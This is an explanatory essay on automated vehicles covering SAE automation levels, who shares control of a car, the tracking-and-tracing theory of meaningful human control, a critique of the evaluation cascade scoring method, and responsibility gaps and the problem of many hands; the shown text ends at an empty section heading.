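# How the Organisation Around an AI System Erodes Human Control: Automated Vehicles as a Case

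## Automated driving and the people who share control of it

Automated driving is the sustained use of hardware and software to do part or all of the driving of a road vehicle. Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is a simple form. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count, because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driving to the person. At the most automated end, taxis in some cities carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Most automated vehicles are private cars that steer and hold their speed while someone sits behind the wheel and watches.

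NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the driver of a car with a supervised driving system as fully responsible for driving it, yet the driver may have very little chance of preventing a crash. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on these systems, gives the example of a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row. Hardly any driver will still be ready to brake at the thousandth. If the car runs that one, it may crash even though the driver has working pedals and a clear duty to use them.

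The driver's inattention is part of the explanation, and people are bad at watching a machine that almost never errs. But people outside the car made the choices that put the driver in that position. Engineers built a feature that needed supervision but failed so rarely that supervising it was dull. A company decided how to describe it to buyers. Officials allowed it onto the road or had no power to keep it off.

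A *sociotechnical system* is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and infrastructure that shape how it behaves. For an automated car, this includes the driver, the software, the test engineers, the painted lane lines and the traffic code. *Eroded control* is a loss of the power or knowledge people need to steer such a system, often while their formal duty to control it stays the same. The driver at the thousandth stop sign has lost power. A regulator can lose knowledge if a manufacturer changes a car's software a month after officials approve it, because the officials then have authority over behaviour they have never examined.

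### Who does what at each level

*J3016* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, provides the usual vocabulary for dividing driving between person and machine. It sorts driving automation features into six levels according to who does each of three jobs. The first is steering and controlling speed, and the second is watching the road and reacting to what is there. The third is the fallback, which means continuing to drive or bringing the vehicle to a safe stop when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

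| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | No automation |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | User, after a take-over request or an evident fault | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
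| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

A Level 2 product is a driver assistance system. Its driver must supervise constantly, watching both the road and the system and correcting mistakes without waiting for a warning. PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tells people they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". A missed obstacle at this level is not necessarily a malfunction, because SAE International does not count a brief lapse as a system failure if it comes from the inherent limits of the design.

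Levels 3 to 5 are *automated driving systems*, and the person's job changes completely. A Level 3 user may stop watching the road but must respond to a *take-over request*, a signal from the vehicle telling a human to resume driving. SAE International compares this to a telephone, which a person can notice ringing without having watched it. After the request, the system continues driving for at least several seconds. Some failures bring no request. If a tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the user has to notice and act, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, warns that the same is true of mechanical faults in general. The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) still requires a human to drive at Level 3 after either an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction.

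Some of the research literature blurs the distinction between Level 2 and Level 3 duties. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025), which came out of a workshop with 11 experts and researchers at Delft University of Technology, describes a Level 3 vehicle as driving itself "if supervised by a human", who must stay vigilant at all times. Constant supervision is the Level 2 duty. The difference matters because people fail at the two duties for different reasons. A Level 2 driver may stop supervising because their attention drifts on a long, dull drive, while a Level 3 user, who is allowed to read email, may be unable to make sense of the traffic in the seconds available to take over. The workshop's experts thought it unrealistic to rely on a Level 3 user to intervene. They may well be right, but that claim needs evidence about take-overs rather than vigilance.

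There are also no steps between the levels. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), someone who worked on the 2021 edition rejected the popular label "Level 2-Plus", saying that the person in the driver's seat either has to supervise or does not.

The manufacturer assigns a feature's level of automation. SAE International accepts that no set of tests could conclusively establish the level, so the level describes what the designers intend the person and the system to do, not what they actually do. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still classified as the user who is ready to take over, and a Level 1 driver who ignores the road is still classified as the driver. This is a reasonable way to build a vocabulary, and the 2026 edition states plainly that it is not a safety standard. But a label can be correct while nobody is watching the road, so "the driver supervises"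 describes the driver's assigned role and is not evidence that the driver is supervising.

### One journey

In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels. A woman who commutes from a village to a city an hour away works at all three. At the *strategic* level she decides to go by car, leave at seven and take the motorway. At the *tactical* level she chooses her speed, changes lanes and judges whether to overtake a lorry. At the *operational* level she makes the small steering and braking corrections that keep the car in its lane, mostly without thinking.

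Automation takes over these levels from the bottom up. A driver assistance system takes over operational work and leaves tactical judgement largely to the driver. An automated driving system handles both. People still make the strategic choices, although in a taxi or delivery fleet the operator's software may choose the timing, route and even destination for purposes the operator has set.

The level of automation at a given moment depends on the *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. This domain can be very narrow. SAE International's examples include a vehicle for use on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour, and a feature for slow motorway traffic in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks.

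One car can have features at several levels, and the commuter's might. She drives the village lanes herself, then switches on a Level 2 feature on the motorway and supervises it. When traffic builds up, a Level 3 feature for motorway jams becomes available, and she turns it on and answers her messages. When the jam clears, the car is about to leave that feature's operational design domain, so it issues a take-over request and she becomes the driver again. If she fails to respond, some cars will stop in their lane and switch on the hazard lights. In the city she gets out and a Level 4 parking feature parks the car. Her duties have changed four or five times within the hour, while the seat, wheel and pedals have stayed the same. To carry out those duties correctly, she had to know at each point which feature was on.

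In SAE International's scheme, Level 3 and 4 systems block engagement outside their operational design domain, but at Level 2 the driver decides whether it is appropriate to switch the feature on. She therefore has to respect limits that engineers set, and she knows those limits only from the owner's manual, the dealer or her own experience. Conditions can also go beyond those limits during a drive, when lane lines fade, rain starts or a road crew sets out cones.

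### What is on the road in late 2026

Supervised Level 2 systems dominate in private cars. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving for use on all kinds of road, with the driver supervising throughout. Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on particular highways. Level 3 is rare. BMW and Mercedes-Benz have both offered it. Mercedes-Benz's version worked in motorway jams at up to 40 miles per hour, but the company withdrew it in January 2026 in favour of a forthcoming Level 2 system. Level 4 exists mainly as driverless taxis in selected cities. Waymo opened its service to riders in 2020. Trucks may follow soon. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that PlusAI plans to deploy factory-built Level 4 heavy trucks commercially in 2027, and that it rated its safety case, the structured argument that the truck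 is acceptably safe, as 93.4% ready. No Level 5 product exists yet.

### Who can decide what, and when

SAE International's levels are based on three actors: the user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle. These are enough to classify features, but they leave out nearly everyone who decided what the user would face months or years earlier. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* argues that policymakers, manufacturers, road authorities and surrounding road users also need ways to influence how the vehicle behaves. The same is true of suppliers, passengers and remote staff.

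During the trip, the **driver** can act faster than anyone else. She chooses when to engage a feature, and at Levels 1 to 3 it disengages as soon as she requests it. If she is watching the road, she can brake almost at once. She cannot change how the software recognises a cyclist or how early a warning sounds, and she may not know what an overnight update changed.

Suppose she goes home by driverless taxi. She is now a **passenger**, someone in the vehicle who has no role in operating it. She picks the destination and may be able to demand a stop, in some vehicles by pulling an emergency lever. If a Level 4 vehicle has a wheel and pedals, the system may delay returning control to her, for instance until the car is out of a tight bend. The delay is sensible, but it means she no longer has the final say over the next few seconds.

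**Remote staff** support the taxi, and SAE International distinguishes between their jobs. A dispatcher puts the vehicle into service. A remote assistant gives it information or advice when it cannot proceed. For example, if a taxi stops for an object in its lane, the assistant might look through the cameras, see an empty bag and instruct the vehicle to drive on. A remote driver, unlike an assistant, brakes and steers the vehicle in real time. One person may hold more than one of these jobs. The assistant has power only briefly, when the vehicle is already in difficulty, and depends on what the cameras show.

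The **manufacturer** decides the most. Its engineers set the operational design domain, the form of the take-over request and the level of automation before sale, and they can revise much of this afterwards by software update. However, participants in the Delft workshop thought that manufacturers knew too little about traffic systems and driver training. **Suppliers**, which sell cameras, radar, chips and software to the manufacturer, make many of their decisions even earlier, when they design a component or agree its specification. A supplier may know exactly which lighting conditions make its camera perform badly, but not what drivers will be told about this weakness.

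A road authority decides on lane markings, signs, speed limits and roadworks. Its changes can take years, as with a new junction, or happen overnight, as with a lane closure. Its decisions can affect automated driving even if it has no policy on the subject. If a system needs clearly visible lane lines, for example, postponing a repainting job can put a stretch of road outside the system's operational design domain without the driver or the manufacturer having any part in the decision.

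**Regulators** decide what companies may sell or operate and on what conditions, and they can investigate after crashes come to light. Their powers differ considerably between countries, and many of the rules are new. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems was formally approved in June. China followed in August with a mandatory national safety standard, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Regulation of this kind works slowly and in advance, so no official can intervene in the second before a particular car crashes.

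**Other road users** can act in the moment, but only for themselves, by crossing, braking or waving a car through. Under SAE International's definitions, a driver who flashes headlamps to encourage someone to overtake is not a remote driver, and neither is a police officer who tells traffic over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign. Both create conditions that the system may detect. Whether the car then responds as a human driver would depends on software finished long before. People outside the car often cannot tell whether a person or a system is driving, which is why Mercedes-Benz and BMW built turquoise marker lights into the front and rear of their Level 3 cars.

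## Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

An automated car has no single controller. *Meaningful human control* is a theory of what must be true for people to still control such a system. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one capable person must know what the system can do and that they may be held responsible for it.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets after launch without further human intervention. The campaign group Article 36 argued that humans, "not computers and their algorithms", must stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars took up the phrase but disagreed about what it required. Some said that a person must approve each attack shortly before it happens. Others thought that a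 commander who had followed NATO's targeting procedures beforehand kept enough control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it. The paper is mainly about weapons but also applies the definition to self-driving cars.

### From free will to machines

The tracking and tracing account of meaningful human control starts from a theory of moral responsibility. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what sort of control people need over their everyday actions to be responsible for them. Both are compatibilists, meaning they think people can be responsible for what they do even if every action has ordinary physical and psychological causes. Their answer, *guidance control*, concerns the process, or "mechanism", that leads a person to act.

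The mechanism has to be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a broad enough range of circumstances the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see an injured stranger in the street and know they ought to help, but be unable to leave the house. The mechanism also has to be the person's own. They must see that their decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because they chose that method, whereas a brainwashed person didn't choose the mechanism behind their decisions.

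This theory suits machines because it doesn't tie responsibility to a special power of the human mind. If it did, nobody would be responsible for any part of a decision handed to a computer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. They adapt the theory's requirement of responsiveness to reasons into their tracking condition, and its requirement of ownership into their tracing condition.

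### Tracking

*Tracking* requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a decision-making system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and that someone must be able to demonstrate and verify that it is. The condition applies no matter how many models, programs and devices separate a person from the final effect.

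This sense of "responsive" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it if it were false, and would have held it if it were true. Similarly, the test for a machine is whether its behaviour would have changed to match if the facts or the human reasons had been different.

One of their examples is an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A driving system can go wrong in the same way. A car might have stopped for every pedestrian so far because it detects the stripes of a crossing, and it would then drive on when a child steps out between parked cars. A good record is therefore weak evidence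 of tracking unless someone has also tested the system in different circumstances.

Probabilistic systems can still meet the condition, since it does not require perfection. But someone has to decide how reliable a system must be, and the answer may differ between a care robot and a shop robot.

### Tracing

*Tracing* is the condition that at least one person in the system's design or use understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven spell out two things that this person must understand, or be in a position to understand:

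- the capabilities of the system and the possible effects of using it;
- that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them, because of how the system affects the world and the role they occupy.

The same individual has to meet both requirements. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits very well but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimate what the weapon can do. No one then has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody meets the tracing condition and that there is arguably a *responsibility gap*, a harmful outcome for which responsibility is difficult or impossible to attribute to any person.

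The word "tracing" comes from cases in which responsibility leads back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving carefully when the crash happens, but is responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. With machines, responsibility can lead back to a different person. A pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will allow a safe response in an emergency. The pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for this check, and if one of them has failed at their job, responsibility may lead back to them. Designers have to make the user's check reasonably easy.

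Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would probably reject a carmaker's claim that the owner's manual puts every buyer "in a position to understand". The phrase seems to allow that reading, but they also say that tracing needs people who are able and motivated to prevent harm beforehand. They want evidence about what drivers can do in practice, and training where drivers fall short.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. To gain an advantage, a commander might knowingly use a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count that weapon as under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly to blame.

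### More than a person in the loop

People often describe a system as safe because there is a human "in the loop", meaning that a person takes part somewhere in its operation. The driver at the thousandth stop sign fits that description. So does someone who only presses a button when a light comes on, even if they lack the information to judge whether pressing it is right or have no influence over the parts of the process that matter most.

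Direct operation is a different standard from meaningful human control, and in some ways an easy one to meet. On one reading of Michon's three levels of driving, a car is under an agent's control as long as it responds to that agent's plans, manoeuvres or steering. Software can meet this standard, although nobody can hold software morally responsible. A passenger who has only typed in a destination meets it at the strategic level, which covers plans.

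Meaningful human control requires more than that of the people involved, but none of them has to be near the vehicle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a car that can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. If planners give automated vehicles their own lanes, so that the car never meets a cyclist, it may still be under meaningful human control even though nobody is steering it.

More automation can increase this kind of control. A driver who lets the car steer still wants to arrive safely. If she falls asleep, a car that responds to every touch of the pedals but can't detect her condition follows her momentary intentions but not her plan to arrive safely. A car that detected her condition and pulled over would be more automated and would track her reasons better. Giving up the steering therefore doesn't necessarily erode a driver's control.

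### Near and distant reasons

To apply the tracking condition, a designer has to know which reasons are relevant. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, adds moral reasons, such as respecting regulations, to Michon's strategic, tactical and operational ones. If a driver has a tactical reason to change lanes smoothly, the car should change lanes in a way that she finds smooth.

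Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ordered such reasons on a *proximity scale*. *Proximal* reasons, like an intention to brake, are close to the vehicle's behaviour at a given moment. *Distal* reasons, like a plan to drive home, are further away, and a traffic law is further still. Distance depends on time and complexity. A distal reason usually comes earlier and includes many simpler ones, as the plan to drive home includes every turn and change of speed on the way. Only the order of the reasons matters, so when someone on Earth steers a Mars rover around a crater, the intention to steer is still the most proximal reason involved, despite a delay of about 14 minutes.

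Several reasons can explain one movement. For example, a car leaves the motorway because the driver wants to take the exit, because she is going home, and because she wants an early night before work. Michon's model covers only the driver's tasks, but the proximity scale also includes people outside the car. On this view, even a legislator can be one of the car's controllers.

Their reasons can conflict. Suppose the car is steering itself along a narrow village road behind a cyclist. The commuter is late and wants to pass now. The law requires a gap of 1.5 metres between car and bicycle. The lane is too narrow for that, but the law allows a car to cross the centre line to leave the gap if the road ahead is clear. The manufacturer trusts its software only between lane markings, so its engineers have programmed the car never to cross the line.

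- If the car squeezes past inside its lane, it does what the driver and the manufacturer want and breaks the law.
- If it crosses the line, it respects the driver's wish and the law but goes beyond the manufacturer's limit.
- If it waits, the legislator and the manufacturer get what they want and the driver is late.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple rule for such conflicts. The car follows the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. Here the law is the most distal reason and the driver's wish to pass is the most proximal, so the car waits. They present the rule as one possible policy, which puts safety ahead of the driver's freedom. Another designer could give more weight to proximal reasons and let her overrule the car. The rule would also settle a conflict among her own reasons, since she presumably cares more about reaching work without injuring anyone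 than about passing this cyclist.

### Adding the vehicle and the road

The original scale concerned humans and their reasons. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) extended it into an *integrated system proximity framework*, which adds parallel rows for the vehicle and the infrastructure and explicitly includes designers and policymakers among the human agents.

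Vehicles and roads have no reasons of their own, but people build reasons into them, and the framework helps locate these. In the vehicle, distal reasons are found in vehicle legislation and the operational design domain, and more proximal ones in the goals and constraints of the control software. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, gives the example of an update that makes a vehicle more cautious, with a low top speed and a larger distance from other vehicles. In the infrastructure, road design is distal, while traffic signals, signs and lane markings are more proximal.

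In the cyclist example, the framework widens the choice of remedies. The road authority could build a separate cycle path so that the three reasons no longer conflict there. The manufacturer could improve the software until the car can cross the line safely. Calvert, Johnsen and George also recommend a buffer between the reasons engineers build into the car and the human reasons they are trying to match. This might be extra time for handing over control, or a request that the driver confirm a manoeuvre.

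They admit that exactly where some components sit on the scale is open to discussion, but say this isn't critical to achieving meaningful human control. That seems fair if the framework only sorts components, but less convincing if a designer uses the scale to decide which reason takes priority. Suppose someone ranks the commuter's plan to be at work by nine as more distal than the manufacturer's lane limit. The plan now takes priority and, since the law permits crossing the line, the car overtakes. Changing the ranking has changed the manoeuvre, although the people and their reasons are the same as before.

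### Scoring control with the evaluation cascade

Tracing is harder to map, because it concerns what people know and how they see their own role. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, proposed a way to analyse how far an automated driving system is under meaningful human control. Its scoring method for tracing is the *evaluation cascade*. As the four authors later restated it with colleagues, an assessor rates each potential agent on four aspects, using a six-point scale with a top score of 5:

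1. the exercise of operational control over the vehicle;
2. the involvement of a human agent;
3. that agent's ability to understand and use the system;
4. that agent's ability to understand their moral responsibility for it.

For each aspect, the assessor keeps only the highest score that any human agent achieved. The assessor then works down the list, carrying forward the lower of the current score and the result so far. Whatever remains after the fourth aspect is the final score. If s(i, k) is person i's score on aspect k, the calculation comes to:

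final score = the minimum over k of [the maximum over i of s(i, k)]

The published example is a vehicle that either a human or an automated control system can drive. The best scores were 5 for operational control, 4 for human involvement, 2 for understanding the system and 2 for understanding one's responsibility. The running result goes from 5 to 4 to 2 and stays at 2, so the vehicle scores 2 out of 5. The 5 and the 4 are the automated control system's scores, although the rule is to use the best score among humans. The result would still be 2 unless the best human score for either aspect was below 2.

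Using the minimum is sensible because an average would let excellent steering make up for nobody understanding the system. The problem is taking the maximum first. For example, a driver might be able to brake and know she is responsible but badly misjudge what her car can do, while an engineer knows exactly what the car can do but regards crashes as the driver's problem. The scores below are invented to illustrate this case.

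| Aspect | Driver | Engineer | Best score | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Human involvement | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Understanding the system | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Understanding one's responsibility | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The car gets the highest possible score because the cascade combines the driver's sense of duty with the engineer's knowledge, even though no one person has both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven found that no one met the tracing condition in the same situation with programmers and commanders.

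The cascade's authors justify the maximum by saying that, if one agent performs an aspect perfectly, control may already be guaranteed. That works for braking, where one good driver is enough. It doesn't work for understanding and responsibility, because tracing requires both in the same person. A small change to the rule would fix this. The assessor would take the lower of each person's last two scores, and only then pick the best person:

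tracing score = the maximum over i of [the minimum of s(i, 3) and s(i, 4)]

The driver and the engineer each get 1, which lowers the car's final score from 5 to 1. The repaired rule can never give a higher result than the original, so 2 is the highest possible score in the published example. That score is correct if one person earned both of the 2s; otherwise, the true score may be lower. In either case, the finding that the vehicle did badly still holds.

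In the cascade's defence, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow a group, not only a single person, to hold both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so an engineering team that shares both might qualify. But a driver and an engineer who never meet are hardly a group in that sense. The full table also keeps the individual scores, so an attentive assessor would notice the split, though a regulator who saw only the final figure would not. The table's developers call it a compressed version that users can expand and refine.

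### Whose reasons count?

Critics object that the theory doesn't say whose reasons a system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede this, since their definition requires only that the reasons be human ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account of how people might oversee AI agents, argues that the substance of meaningful control depends on whose reasons count. The car that waits behind the cyclist tracks the legislator's reasons but not the driver's wish to pass. So a manufacturer could pick whichever reasons its car already tracks and claim that the car is under meaningful human control.

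Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that the choice is moral and political and depends on the setting. Their partial answer for cars is that an automated vehicle should always obey the traffic rules set by the public authority, and should sometimes follow unwritten conventions that serve road users' interests, but perhaps not an individual driver's peculiar reading of either. The proximity scale is a further reply because it gives designers an ordered list of candidates to argue about. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a recent restatement of the theory, also accepts that tracking is not value neutral.

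The reply is reasonable, since we wouldn't expect a theory of control to settle traffic law. But it means that nobody can assess the claim that a car is under meaningful human control until the person making it has named the people whose reasons the car tracks and explained who chose those people.

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* raises a harder problem about which kind of reason the theory needs. A *motivating* reason is what actually moves someone, such as the commuter's hurry. A *normative* reason counts in favour of an action whether or not anyone cares about it, as ice on the road counts in favour of slowing down. The paper argues that a system under meaningful human control has to track normative reasons. But on some moral theories, including many forms of consequentialism, normative reasons are the same for everyone. If everyone has the same reason to avoid hitting the cyclist,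 then a car that avoids the cyclist tracks everyone's reasons equally, and its behaviour doesn't single out anyone as the responsible controller. Defenders of the theory who want tracking to help assign responsibility would have to reject those moral theories. The paper offers them three ways forward.

When the commander knowingly uses an unlawful weapon, the weapon fails the tracking condition if only normative reasons count, because nothing justified the attack. Yet the commander is clearly responsible. Blame seems to be assigned mostly through tracing, which this objection doesn't affect. The objection is more damaging to the idea that tracking can also be used to identify who is responsible.

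### Can anyone apply it?

A more practical complaint is that the theory is too abstract to use. Calvert and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that it is a philosophy of control whose abstract principles had slowed its use in practice. Its defenders have mainly responded by building tools. *Meaningful human control* (2021) treats tracking and tracing as high-level design requirements and derives more concrete properties from them. Other researchers have written parts of the theory as equations, including a model of an automated car that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist while balancing safety against arriving on time. They could include only what they knew how to quantify, so they had to leave out, for example, how a society's values change the risks it will accept.

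Researchers have only recently begun to test directly for meaningful human control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports that the literature still lacked methods for judging directly whether the interaction between a driver and an automated system supports it. The paper proposes combining measurements of behaviour with questionnaires and drivers' own accounts, and demonstrates the method on two ways of dividing the work. In *haptic shared control*, driver and system act on the controls together and the driver can feel the system's input. In *traded control*, one hands the driving over to the other. The method partly measures whether drivers experience meaningful control, which is useful but easy to misread. A driver who overestimates her car may feel thoroughly in control of it, so the behavioural measurements are needed to detect her mistake.

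*CARE Drive* (2026) tests tracking from the machine's side. It examines whether driving decisions by vision-language models, which are AI models that process images and text, change systematically in response to explicit human reasons. For the overtaking car, a tester could vary how much of a hurry the driver is in or the legal passing distance, and see whether the decision changed in a sensible direction. This is close to Nozick's original idea of asking what would have happened if things had been different. The test is easier than real traffic, where a car has to pick up most human reasons without anyone stating them.

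Tracing has no equally direct test. An investigator can find out whether an engineer knew that a camera performed badly in low sun, but it is much harder to establish whether the engineer saw themselves as partly responsible for the resulting crashes. The cascade leaves this to the assessor's judgement.

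## How shared control can leave no one responsible

If nobody both understands a driving system and accepts responsibility for it, there may be no one to blame for a crash. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience would make such cases common. Most of the later debate is about whether he was right and, if so, how much it matters.

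### When the machine learns

Matthias starts with how people usually assign responsibility for machines. A manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. The same rule applies to a candle, although its manual is unwritten. Someone who burns the house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

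Learning machines upset this arrangement. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control to bring about a different result.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, so its makers can neither predict nor control what it does in a particular situation.
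3. Often the operator cannot supervise it either, because it has more information than the operator or works too fast.
4. So nobody has enough knowledge and control to be responsible for some of the harm these machines do.
5. Blaming somebody anyway would be unjust.

Matthias adds that society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. In one example, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer installed a sound algorithm, but the lift has adjusted itself since then. Because it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable. If it stores what it has learned in a neural network, nobody can read that knowledge from the network's numerical weights. Engineers can only give it test cases and watch what it does.

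The second premise is the weaker one. Some driving software does not change on the road between updates, although its makers may still be unable to explain its behaviour. More importantly, a company can know that errors will happen even if it cannot predict a particular one. Matthias rejects this reply because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that the next one will. But a carmaker can be responsible for taking a risk without being certain of the outcome in each case. If it knows roughly how often its cars will fail to detect a stopped vehicle and sells them anyway, it has chosen to expose people to that danger.

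Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, similarly think it legitimate to blame a manager who puts a car on public roads while well aware that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. Matthias concedes something close to this in a footnote, allowing that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

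### Four kinds of gap

Matthias wrote mainly about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "responsibility" covers at least four things, and that AI can create a gap in each. The car crash example for culpability is theirs. The other examples below adapt their cases of a doctor who cannot explain a computer's diagnosis, a government that relies on private software, and engineers who think only about technical benefits.

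| Gap | What is missing | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | An automated car causes an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their part in events to others | A car swerves into a cyclist, and neither the driver nor the engineers can tell the cyclist why |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public decision to the public | A city admits driverless taxis on the strength of a contractor's secret risk software and cannot tell residents how it judged them safe |
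| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | An engineer makes lane-keeping smoother and regards misuse by drivers as another department's problem |

The two accountability gaps can have causes other than the difficulty of understanding the technology. A company's engineers may fully understand why the car swerved, but to keep its methods from competitors, the company may forbid them to discuss it. In public agencies, software moves discretion from officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts whom citizens never see.

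Active responsibility concerns what people should do before a crash, so this gap can exist for years without one. In one form of the gap, people don't realise they have a duty. In the other, they know about it but lack the training to carry it out or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

Closing one responsibility gap may leave another open. Investigators may be able to explain every step of a crash to the victim, but if nobody could have foreseen it, there may still be no one to blame. The gaps can also make each other worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on a good excuse will have less reason to be careful.

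None of this requires a machine that learns. Large bureaucracies and companies were producing gaps in culpability long before they had any AI.

### Many hands

In 1980 Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials, described what philosophers now call the *problem of many hands*, in which many people contribute to a harm and it is unclear how to divide the responsibility among them. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, illustrate it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. An assistant boatman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and a colleague had not checked them. The ship was already unstable, and the bulkheads on its car deck were not watertight.

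Automated driving involves even more people and organisations. For a single car, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count the driver, the carmaker, a supplier of digital systems, a machine-learning company, other drivers whose trips provided data, a standards agency, a traffic authority and a licensing agency. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the supposedly new responsibility gap created by AI can be reduced to the problems of many hands and collective agency.

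When many people contribute to an outcome and none of them controls it, they can still be responsible for it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give the example of two factories that pollute a river and kill its fish, when pollution from only one would not have killed them. Either factory could have saved the fish by itself, so both are responsible. They call this *diffusion* of responsibility and count it as a separate problem because each factory can blame the other.

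Jiang and Naumov do find a responsibility gap in a different arrangement. In many US states, a condemned prisoner's petition to stop the execution succeeds only if both a clemency board and the governor support it. Suppose both refuse, and the prisoner turns out to be innocent. Jiang and Naumov count a person as responsible only if that person had an action that would have prevented the outcome *whatever anyone else did*. The board had no such action because the governor could still have refused, and the governor had none because the board had already refused, so by this test nobody is responsible.

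The test is useful for describing who had the power to stop something, but it excuses people too easily when used to assign blame. A board that should have supported the petition can't excuse itself by saying that the governor would have turned it down anyway. It could have done its part, and it knew what was at stake. Jiang and Naumov mention a rival approach that would hold both parties responsible, since each refusal was enough to guarantee the execution. Likewise, if a car is safe only when an engineer and a driver both do their jobs, and both neglect them, each is to blame.

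Divided control leaves a responsibility gap only if every contributor has a valid excuse. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, set out three conditions for blame. The person must be capable of responding to moral reasons, must have performed the act or caused the result, and must have known, or should have known, that it was wrong or would have unacceptable consequences. An excuse is something about the situation that keeps one of these conditions from being met.

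In a large organisation, the likely excuses are ignorance and inability, but neither is automatically valid. Blame can lead back to an earlier decision, as with a drunk driver, or to another person. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this indirect blame. For example, if you sabotage a friend's car, you may be to blame if your friend crashes it.

The repaired argument looks like this:

1. Several people's actions together caused a harm.
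2. Each of them either could not have known enough to prevent it or lacked the power to do so.
3. No one was at fault earlier for that ignorance or inability.
4. So no one deserves blame.

This version works, but it is much harder to use because an investigator has to check the second and third premises for each person separately, and one person without an excuse defeats the conclusion.

Eroded control and responsibility gaps tend to occur together because an organisation can separate knowledge of a fault from the power to fix it. A person who has both has no excuse for failing to act. When they are divided between two people, both may have an excuse, because one could not fix the fault and the other did not know about it.

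### The same crash on three sets of facts

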